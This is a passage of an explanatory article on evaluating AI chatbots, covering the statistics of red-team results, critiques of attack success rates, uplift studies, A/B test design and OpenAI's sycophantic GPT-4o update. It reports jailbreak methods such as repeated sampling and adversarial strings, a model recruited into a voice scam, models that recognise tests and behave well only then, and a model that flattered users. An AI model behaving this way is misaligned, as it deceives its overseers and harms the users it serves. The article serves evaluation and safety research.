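| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | about 1/8 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 50% |

A test is informative only if it separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones. A high attack success rate against unsafe systems (q1) does not show that the test can do this, because q1 is the same in every row of the table.

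The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the campaigns are independent and that the system is one of two fixed types with known values of q1 and q0. A real chatbot could fall between the types. The values in the table are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them for any red team.

An organisation can estimate q1 with a positive control, a system it knows is unsafe. The agency could put an old fault back into the closed copy of the chatbot, such as a lookup service that releases any record, and ask ten new teams to test it without telling them about the fault. If nine teams found it, q1 would be about 0.9 for faults of that kind, though perhaps much lower for subtler ones. Estimating q0 is harder because the agency would need a chatbot it already knew was acceptable. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build reference models with known dangerous abilities but almost never report how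 often their tests detect them.

Even a large set of ordinary questions does little to distinguish the two types when the failure is rare. Suppose an unsafe chatbot discloses data in 1 in 50,000 conversations and an acceptable one in 1 in 100,000. A thousand clean conversations give a likelihood ratio of 0.99. To lower the ratio to 1/10, the agency would need about 230,000 clean conversations, more than a month's traffic. The agency could learn more from a few skilled campaigns, provided they succeed much more often against the unsafe chatbot.

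How low the ratio should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an official considers releasing an unsafe chatbot 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, the ratio must be 1/100 or less under the formula. Two failed campaigns of the better sort would bring it to 1/81, which is slightly too high, and a third would bring it to 1/729.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. The example uses 520 prompts and assumes a failure rate of 1% for the unsafe model and 0.5% for the acceptable one. The arithmetic is right, but at those rates the unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times and the acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure would therefore also favour the acceptable model, though less strongly than no failures would. This comparison is about how often a model fails. If the agency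 wants to know whether the chatbot can reveal a stranger's record at all, one reproduced disclosure is still enough to show that it can.

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may be false if the model can detect the test. If an unsafe model recognised half of the campaigns and behaved well in those, q1 would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the ratio for one failed campaign would rise from 1/9 to about 0.6. The testers might not notice this drop, because their positive control could be a model that never recognises tests. Further campaigns would also add less evidence than the formula suggests, because the model's ability to recognise tests would affect them all.

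Defences that block every attack in a fixed set can also fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### Comparing attack success rates

Organisations often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a repair has worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such claims lack support. They compare the practice with a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for those on the old one. A large difference between the two figures would not show that the new drug was better.

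Attack success rates from red teaming can be meaningfully compared if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example of incoherence comes from an earlier study of two ways to make a language model answer harmful requests. One method varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and the other added a string of characters to the request. Their success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. But the researchers collected 392 replies to each request under the first method and counted a success if the most harmful-looking one passed their check. They collected only one reply to each request under the second. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could account for much of the gap.

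Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone would work. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. They collected 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, their automated judge rated at least one reply harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks work little better than repeating a plain request.

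Measurement can go wrong even if both systems get the same number of tries. Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported attack success rates of over 80% in this category for two OpenAI models. Many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

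The judge may also make different mistakes on different systems. Imagine two chatbots that both give a harmful reply to half of the attacks. On the first chatbot's replies, the judge catches 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 16% of the others. On the second's, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, when two automated judges often misclassified one of its types of safe response as harmful.

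To compare its present chatbot with a new version, the benefits agency would need to use the same attacks, number of tries and definition of success for both. Its staff would also need to check a sample of the judge's decisions on each version separately. If testers had developed the attacks against the present chatbot, the new version might resist them only because nobody had adapted them to it. Giving the testers equal time to attack each version would make the comparison fairer. Even then, the result would show which version better resisted these testers, but it would not measure the rate of harm among claimants.

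Chouldechova and colleagues criticise numerical comparisons, but they accept that red teaming can serve as a kind of "existence proof" by producing examples of behaviour that nobody had anticipated. An agency that finds a leak in its lookup service can fix the leak without calculating a rate.

### "Security theater" and the value of discovery

In 2024, Feffer and Sinha used the term "security theater" to criticise the use of red teaming as an all-purpose answer to regulators' concerns. They examined six cases and found that the organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three, and that outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. They also worried that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while outside testers who might recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

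They also doubted that researchers were looking for the right harms. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt exclusively with harms that they thought everyone would condemn, such as the leaking of private information. Still, in all six cases, they found that red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They wanted organisations to keep red teaming alongside other evaluations, with clearer aims and fuller reports.

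Developers usually respond to a red team's findings by retraining the model on the prompts that caused trouble, and may repeat this cycle several times. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) go further than the previous criticism and argue that no number of cycles can give a dependable guarantee. Even in ordinary software, testers can try only a fraction of the routes through a program. To infer the reliability of the whole program from that fraction, they have to assume something about how errors are distributed, and the tests cannot confirm the assumption. Spelda and Stritecky also point to new attacks that succeeded against models after this retraining, and to experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards. In their view, companies' public commitments to safety research help to cover the gap between what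 the tests can show and what the companies promise.

Practitioners at Microsoft concede much of this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which says that guaranteeing AI safety through technical advances alone is unrealistic. The paper borrows a more modest goal from cybersecurity, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can serve that goal even if some attack always remains possible.

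The Microsoft team also values red teaming because it can find harms that nobody has yet learned to measure, whereas a benchmark can only measure a harm that someone has already defined. In one operation, the team persuaded a language model to take part in a scam, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The working demonstration could talk to victims without a human caller. The team did not need a success rate to show that such a system was possible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls the practice part of the solution, but only a small part of the tools that organisations should use.

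The critics and the practitioners therefore agree that red teaming cannot guarantee safety. The critics are most persuasive when a company announces that a product "has undergone red teaming" without reporting who tested it, what they tried or what they found. The practitioners' case rests on failures that somebody found and fixed, so it does not support a company that reports only a clean result. One part of the 2024 criticism is also out of date. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a model because of its own tests, although it does not show that a red team could have forced the company to do so.

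### Eliciting a harmful answer and helping someone do harm

A red-teamer who gets a model to explain something dangerous has shown that its safeguards can fail, but not that the explanation would help anyone. Feffer and Sinha note that "how to build a bomb?" has become a standard test question even though related information is available on Wikipedia. Testers use it because developers say their models should refuse to answer, so an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, even if the testers don't think the answer itself is very dangerous.

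Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises don't measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They say the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it, and that reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using a search engine.

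The distinction matters less for some failures than for others. If the chatbot gives a claimant's new address to her abusive former partner, the disclosure itself is the harm, and he may have had no other way to get the address. A red-teamer might also get the chatbot to explain how to hide savings from the agency. That answer would break the agency's rules, but it would add almost nothing to the risk of fraud if the same advice were on the first page of a web search.

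Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift with an experiment that has at least three conditions. Some people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others also use the AI system, and the AI system attempts the task alone. The third condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the system's answer. The researchers then divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. If 10 of 100 volunteers could write a false claim that would pass the agency's checks without the chatbot, and 12 of 100 could with it, the ratio would be 1.2. If 50 could with it, the ratio would be 5.

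The ratio is easy to understand but leaves out the scale of the risk. A rise from 1 in 1,000 people to 5 in 1,000 also gives a ratio of 5, so a decision-maker needs to see both rates. For the gravest harms, researchers cannot ethically use the real task, so they substitute a safe one that resembles it. Success at the substitute may not predict success at the real task.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing uplift studies were often too small or lacked a proper control group. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

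Small studies are especially likely to mislead when nobody in the control group succeeds. No successes among 20 people is another null result, and by the reasoning that gives the 3/n bound, the true success rate without AI could be as high as 14%. Two successes among 20 people with AI would therefore not establish any uplift. The ratio would still be infinite, though, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the AI system has given people an ability they did not have before.

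## How is an A/B test of an AI system carried out?

After the red team has finished with the closed copy, the agency can try the repaired chatbot on real claimants. Version A is the chatbot claimants already use, and version B is the repaired one. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), lists what such a test requires: thousands of users to assign, little influence between the groups, a product that is easy to change, and an agreed measure of success that the organisation can collect in practice. The agency has the users and can easily change its software, but measuring success is harder because somebody has to judge whether each answer was right.

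### The hypothesis and the two versions

The agency first writes down what it expects, for example that version B will reduce the share of conversations with wrong eligibility advice from 4% to 3% without making the chatbot slower or less willing to answer. This prevents staff from searching the results afterwards for something that happened to improve and calling it the aim. The test is needed even when staff are confident in their prediction, because many promising ideas fail. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

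A version includes everything that shapes the reply, such as the model, its instructions, the documents it can look up and the web page around it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes Microsoft's tests of a tool that suggests code as programmers type. In one test, the researchers kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the programmer had ignored it. The number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22%. If the agency changed both the model and the web page at the same time, it could not tell which change produced the result.

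*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field experiment with AI sales assistants, gave every model the same chat window, instructions, tools and time limit so that differences in these would not affect the comparison. An agency that only has to decide whether to release version B can change several things at once, as long as it does not credit the result to any one of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made several changes at once in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, rebuilding Airbnb's customer-support assistant with a new design, new instructions and further training.

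Live tests take time and expose people to mistakes, so developers usually screen candidate versions first. Microsoft's Copilot team tried each candidate on 19 hand-picked cases, ran the promising ones through four larger sets of recorded tasks, and then used the versions that passed in its own work. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) uses scores from recorded conversations to rank candidates for a limited number of live tests.

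### The unit of randomisation

The agency can assign messages, conversations, claimants or whole offices to the two versions. This choice affects what users experience and which measures the experimenters can use (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, *Choosing a Randomization Unit*, 2020).

Assigning each message separately gives the most units, but it fails if the system uses earlier messages as input. Suppose a claimant mentions her savings and version B wrongly replies that she does not qualify. Her next message goes to version A, which uses that reply and tells her not to bother with the form. The log then records the second mistake under version A, even though version B caused it.

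Picking a version at random for every message can distort the result. Suppose every conversation has two replies, and any mistake in the first carries over into the second. Version A makes a new mistake in 4% of replies and version B in 2%. If each claimant stays with one version, the second reply is wrong about 8% of the time with A and 4% with B. If the agency instead picks a version at random for every message, the first reply is wrong 3% of the time, whichever version writes the second. The second reply is then wrong about 7% of the time with A and 5% with B, so the measured difference is about 2 percentage points, half the true difference.

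Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain that conversations are path-dependent, because each message helps to determine the ones that follow. They distinguish the effect of assigning someone to a version from the effect of a single message within a conversation, and each needs its own design and assumptions. A test that switches versions between messages might show how one reply changes a conversation that both versions have helped to write. More data would not make that result represent actual use, because no claimant would have such a conversation after release.

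Randomising by conversation works if nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. If the chatbot keeps notes on each claimant, the notes version B makes on Monday can affect version A's answers on Thursday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that stored memories sometimes worsened its model's sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Carry-over can also happen without stored notes, because claimants remember what they have been told.

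For these reasons, versions are usually assigned by user. Each claimant sees the same version on every visit, and the agency can measure her outcomes over several conversations. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, warn that many sites recognise visitors only by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone who uses both a phone and a library computer would then count as two people and might see both versions. The agency can avoid this by requiring claimants in the test to log in.

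If users influence one another, it is better to assign versions by office. For example, if caseworkers use the chatbot and compare its answers, staff assigned to version A will soon learn version B's answers. The agency could give everyone in an office the same version, but the test would then need many more conversations.

### The main measure and the guardrails

The main measure has to show an effect within the few weeks of a test and still reflect the organisation's long-term goal. The agency wants people to receive the benefits they are entitled to, but it may take months to establish whether they do. The share of conversations with wrong eligibility advice is a reasonable substitute.

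A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse, even if the main measure improves. Version B might give wrong advice less often because it refuses to answer difficult questions, so the agency should count refusals. It should also track reply times and requests for a human. The agency should immediately review any disclosure of another person's data, although disclosures are too rare for a test of this size to compare their rates between versions.

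At Airbnb, the old assistant offered to connect the user with a human in 9.6% of its replies, and the new one did so in 2.5%. The drop could have meant that the new assistant solved more problems or that it left more people stuck. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked how often users were handed over to a human. That rate fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%, so making fewer offers did not noticeably reduce access to human help.

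User ratings are a poor main measure for the benefits chatbot. In a study of software-writing agents, users rated only about 5% of interactions (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*). A claimant might also give five stars to a chatbot that wrongly told her she qualified. Someone who knows the benefit rules has to grade the advice, preferably without knowing which version gave it.

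### The sample size

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Experimenters commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. To compare two proportions, p1 and p2, the number of independent observations needed in each group is approximately

n per group = 7.84[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)^2

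The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. A measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), the measured difference will exceed that threshold 80% of the time. The square of 2.8 is 7.84.

To detect a fall in wrong advice from 4% to 3%, the agency needs about 5,300 independent conversations in each group (7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001). The total of 10,600 is less than two days of its traffic, but grading them at five minutes each would take staff about 880 hours.

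If the agency wants to detect an improvement half as large, it needs four times as many users (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*). The table shows this and other changes to the chatbot test, each made separately.

| Test | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 4% to 3%, independent conversations, perfect grading | 5,300 |
| 4% to 3.5% instead | 22,600 |
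| Three conversations per claimant, correlation 0.2 | 7,400 |
| Randomised by office, 500 conversations each, correlation 0.01 | 31,700 |
| Automated grader that catches 90% of wrong advice and wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 15,900 |

The figures for claimants and offices use the same correction that was applied to families of similar red-team questions, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of conversations per claimant or office. A claimant with an unusual case may get wrong advice every time she asks, so three conversations with her provide less information than conversations with three different people. Even a weak correlation within an office makes the correction large because each office has so many conversations. The agency would need about 64 offices in each group.

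The automated grader raises the number of conversations needed because its mistakes hide part of the difference between the versions. It would report wrong advice in 8.4% of version A's conversations and 7.55% of version B's, so a one-point gap would shrink to 0.85 points, with more chance variation. A larger sample would not help if the grader, like some judges of red-team attacks, made different mistakes on the two versions.

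Chen and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of human labels with a large number of automated predictions. Suppose the agency's automated grader flags 8% of 10,000 conversations with version B. Staff grade a separate random sample of 1,000 and find wrong advice in 4%, while the automated grader flags 8.5% of the same sample. The simplest form of the method adds the difference between the two automated figures (8% − 8.5%) to the staff's 4%, giving an estimated wrong-advice rate of 3.5%. The full method weights the automated figures according to how useful they are.

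In Chen and colleagues' tests of software agents, this method narrowed the margins of error by nearly 40% on average compared with an ordinary A/B test. It can correct for a biased grader, provided the conversations with human labels resemble the rest. Chen and colleagues relied on users who chose to leave a rating, and the rated sessions contained more user messages than the unrated ones. The agency can avoid this mismatch by randomly selecting the conversations that staff grade.

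### Assigning claimants and checking the groups

A program can assign users to versions by hashing their IDs. Hashing turns each ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes how Airbnb does this with guest IDs when it tests search rankings. The agency could hash case numbers and assign claimants whose results fall in the lower half to version A and the rest to version B. Each claimant would then get the same version on every visit.

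An even split needs the fewest conversations in total, but an uneven split can expose fewer people to the new version. If version B received only 5% of the traffic, the agency could detect the fall from 4% to 3% with about 2,400 conversations on version B, but it would also need about 46,000 graded conversations on version A. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests of chatbots that play characters, in which each version typically received 10% of the traffic as a compromise between speed, risk and statistical power.

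Before the test, the agency can check its setup with an A/A test, in which both groups get version A. At the usual threshold, about 5% of these tests will show a significant difference by chance. The A/A test in *Selling in the Wild* passed on 98 of 100 sites, so the two failures alone would not point to a fault. The agency can also compare the groups' earlier records. In tests of automated customer support, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) found no material differences between its groups in earlier traffic or in how often chats had gone to a human.

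Once the test is running, the agency checks that the groups have the intended sizes. A gap between the intended and actual sizes that is too large to be plausibly due to chance is called a sample ratio mismatch. Analysts usually check for one with a chi-squared test. For each group, they square the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divide by the expected number, then they add the results for all the groups. If the agency intended an even split of 10,000 claimants but found 5,200 in one group and 4,800 in the other, each group would contribute 200²/5,000, or 8, for a total of 16. Chance would produce a total that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend hiding the test's results if this probability is below about 1 in 1,000.

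A mismatch matters because the missing users are rarely a random selection. If version B sometimes crashed on long questions before the log recorded anything, the claimants with the most complicated cases would disappear from its group, and version B would look better than it was. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported uneven groups in their archive of headline tests from the news site Upworthy. They concluded that a fault in how the site stored copies of its pages had probably stopped it from assigning headlines at random. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive.

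The chi-squared test is designed to be run once. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a sequential version for organisations that want to keep checking the results as users arrive.

### How long to run the test

The agency should run the test for longer than the two days in which it could collect 10,600 conversations, because people who write on a Monday morning may ask different questions from those who write on a Saturday night. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least one full week, and longer if users may react to a change because it is new. Most of Microsoft's Copilot tests lasted at least seven days, and Airbnb's ranking tests usually take three weeks.

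The agency should fix the end date in advance. If staff check the results at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant difference, they will declare a difference about 19% of the time when there is none, instead of 5%. Under a valid sequential rule, staff can check early but need stronger evidence at each check. The simplest rule divides the 5% by the number of planned checks, so a test with four weekly checks would use a threshold of 1.25% each time. If version B starts to cause harm, such as by revealing addresses, the agency should switch it off without waiting for statistical significance.

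A hosted model can also change during the test. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Suppose version A gives wrong advice 4% of the time, and version B's rate rises from 3% to 5% when its underlying model changes halfway through a two-week test. Version B would also average 4%, and the agency would conclude that it made no difference, even though it was better than version A in the first week and worse in the second.

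If both versions use the same hosted model, an update will reach both groups at once, so the comparison will still be fair, but the result may not apply to the model that claimants use afterwards. Where the vendor allows it, the agency should pin the model by requesting one fixed, dated version. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into programs, used two pinned models. The agency can also ask each version the same set of questions every day and investigate if the answers suddenly change.

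### Analysis and decision

Suppose the agency finds wrong advice in 212 of 5,300 conversations with version A (4%) and 159 of 5,300 with version B (3%). If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. At 200,000 conversations a month, that is between about 600 and 3,400 fewer conversations with wrong advice each month. This range is more useful to an official than being told only that the result is significant.

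If claimants had several conversations each, this interval is too narrow. Deng, Lu and Litz warn in *Trustworthy analysis of online A/B tests* that wrongly assuming independence can lead to incorrect conclusions. One remedy is the bootstrap. A program draws claimants at random from the data, with repeats allowed, keeps each claimant's conversations together, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results measures the uncertainty. With three conversations per claimant and a correlation of 0.2 between conversations from the same claimant, the interval would widen to between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

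The same problem arises when researchers send many requests to a model. The study of theories and programs made 320 requests but randomised only 16 blocks, so it treated the requests as repeated measurements within those blocks. In a live test where each claimant has one conversation, the variation in the model's replies needs no special treatment because it is already part of the chance variation between conversations.

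Random assignment supports comparisons between the whole groups, but not between conversations that turned out differently. Within version B's group, wrong advice might be less common in conversations where the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but this could be because the claimants who prompted those questions had easier cases. Fresh and Shin give the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation down while the troll makes it worse, so any difference in their later opinions could come from the people themselves.

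Testing many measures also produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated measures and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. In the second phase of the Copilot work, dismissed suggestions fell by 10%, but the drop was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The agency should base its decision on the main measure and a few guardrails, and use the rest to investigate the causes of any changes.

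Airbnb allows a new search ranking model to launch if it significantly improves the key measures and does not violate the guardrails. The agency has to define a violation carefully. Suppose refusals rise by 0.5 points with version B, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.3. The change is not significant, but the data are compatible with 2,600 more refusals a month. Microsoft's Copilot team delays a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out a decline. It would be clearer to set the largest acceptable increase beforehand, say 1 point, and require the whole interval to lie below it. Version B would then need a longer test.

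### Tests that expose fewer people, or none

Several other methods reduce the number of claimants who receive untested advice. Some of them can still use random assignment.

| Method | Who sees version B | Is it a randomised comparison? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Nobody outside the agency | No, both versions answer the same messages | How claimants respond to version B |
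| Side-by-side ratings | The raters | Only the order of the replies is random | What happens after people act on a reply |
| Paid panel | Recruited participants | Yes, if the agency assigns them at random | Real claims with real consequences |
| Opt-in trial | Volunteers | Only if the agency splits the volunteers at random | Evidence about people who would not volunteer |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of claimants | Yes, while a random group stays on version A | Speed, and precision in the early stages |

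A shadow test runs a new version on real inputs without showing its outputs to users. Zhao and colleagues replayed real requests through both Airbnb assistants while users saw only the old one's replies. In a sample of about 1,000 turns, the old assistant referred to unavailable actions 2.1% of the time and the new one never did, but the new one scored lower for style and tone (68.5 compared with 76.2). Differences between users cannot explain such results, because both systems receive the same messages. However, users' later messages respond to the old assistant, so a shadow test cannot show how a conversation with the new one would have gone. Replies to the same message can vary, so the agency should replay each message several times and average the grades. It would also have to stop the shadow version from changing case records or sending letters.

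Replacing the users with language models would avoid exposing anyone. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude that a test on simulated users must rely on assumptions to recover the effect on people, whereas random assignment makes a test on people correct by design. They add that these assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful. At the agency, simulated claimants could help staff find faults in version B before the live test, but their reactions would be weak evidence of how real claimants would behave.

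In side-by-side ratings, a person reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Comparing the replies removes differences between raters, so the agency may need fewer people. The program should vary which reply comes first, in case raters favour one position. Caseworkers can judge which reply is correct, but claimants may only be able to judge which is clearer or more pleasant.

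A paid panel could use the chatbot to work through invented cases. The agency would know the right answer to each case, so grading would be easy, and no one would lose a benefit because of a mistake. But panels are often too small to detect modest differences. In *MemUse* (2026), a study of chatbots with different kinds of memory, 11 of 29 users tended to prefer the versions with fuller memory, and none of the overall effects was distinguishable from zero. The study had too few users to rule out a modest effect.

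An opt-in trial offers the new version to volunteers, which makes consent easier to get. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases. If every volunteer at the agency got version B, comparing them with everybody else would be misleading, because confident computer users might be more likely to volunteer. Splitting the volunteers at random between A and B would make the comparison fair, but the result would apply only to the kind of people who volunteer.

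A staged rollout releases a version to growing shares of users, with checks between stages. Airbnb's team had human reviewers examine the new assistant before expanding its use. One development version passed the accuracy checks but failed a risk check, which blocked its expansion. When the rollout reached 5%, the live test had about 1,300 users in each group. This was enough to confirm that the new assistant offered human help less often. The share of users who solved their problem without help rose by 5.1 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. A later stage with more users gave a smaller but more precise estimate of that gain. The team also expanded the assistant by region and language. This limits the damage from a fault but is not a randomised comparison, because regions differ in other ways.

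Even when the assignment is random, adding the stages together can mislead the agency. Suppose it handles 50,000 conversations a week and gives version B 5% of them in the first week and 50% in the second. In the first week, version A gives wrong advice in 4% of conversations and version B in 3%. In the second, a rule change makes the questions harder, and the rates rise to 7% and 6%. Version B is one percentage point better in both weeks, but the combined rates are 5.0% for version A and 5.7% for version B, because most of version B's conversations took place in the harder week. Analysts can avoid this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, by comparing the versions within each week and then averaging the differences.

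## What can an A/B test show about performance and safety, and what does it miss?

The agency's test found wrong eligibility advice in 4% of conversations with version A and 3% with version B. Because a program assigned the claimants at random, and the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, the agency can conclude that version B caused the improvement. That conclusion applies only to the claimants in the test, the weeks it ran and the advice that staff graded. It may not hold next April, when new benefit rules come in, or at a neighbouring agency whose claimants are older. The test also didn't measure whether the claimants went on to receive their money.

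### Live results that contradict offline scores

Live tests are valuable partly because offline scores, which developers calculate without exposing users to the new version, can rank the worse version higher. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives one reason. A benchmark gives both models the same prompts, but in real use people adapt their prompts to the model they have. Claimants might write longer messages to a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions, and longer messages might be harder to answer. The model that wins on the shared prompts could then lose in a live test. The paper sets out a condition under which the benchmark and the live test must rank the models the same way, and it recommends running the live test if developers cannot argue that the condition holds.

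Researchers at Meta recorded many such contradictions while testing a conversational assistant. They compared an offline score, from a classifier that predicted whether a user would return within six hours, with the live effect on engagement over seven days. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* reports that one batch of live tests included 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers. In all 22, the live effect was significant and in the opposite direction to the one the offline score had predicted.

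In the next batch, the score made 72 firm predictions. Of these, 24 were right, 31 had the wrong direction, and 17 were for cases where the live test found no clear effect. A corrected score, which the researchers had fitted to earlier live tests and which accounted for the models' tiers, made 75 firm predictions in the same batch. It was right in 58 cases and never had the wrong direction.

The comparisons shared some control groups, so they are not 22 or 72 independent pieces of evidence. The reversals occurred only in comparisons across tiers. Still, a team that had relied on the uncorrected score would have repeatedly chosen the less engaging model. Neither score measured whether the more engaging model was better for its users.

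### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days, even though its A/B test had been successful. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and user feedback. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that together the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

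That account also describes how OpenAI reviewed new models at the time. Staff ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experts inside the company talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although staff also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. After the safety checks, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

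OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and for models that introduced risky new ways for people to use a product. Its account mentions no red teaming of the April update. A team that only played attackers might have missed the fault anyway, but one that also posed as people in distress, as Microsoft's has done, would have had a better chance of finding it.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite the good evaluation and A/B test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users,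 a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

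The A/B test may have measured users' preferences accurately, since they probably did like the new version at first. But OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings to judge it. Good ratings therefore partly showed that the training had worked, and were only weak evidence that the replies were good for people. A measure not used in training would have been a better check.

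OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve the A/B tests. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

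### What later reporting added

For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure at the company.

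The journalists say the vibe check came after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists it first. The order makes little difference, because in both accounts OpenAI had the testers' warning and the test results when it decided. Neither account gives the size of the test or of its effects, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence for HH was.

An A/B test measures differences between two versions, so its result does not show a fault that both share. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If, as seems likely, the A/B test compared HH with the March version, it could only have shown how much worse HH was.

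For the same reason, a system can get worse through a series of updates that each pass an A/B test. Suppose five updates to the benefits chatbot each raise the rate of wrong advice by 0.3 percentage points. A test with 5,300 conversations per group would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting each rise. After the fifth update, the rate would have risen from 4% to 5.5%, which means 3,000 more conversations with wrong advice every month.

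### Approval and welfare

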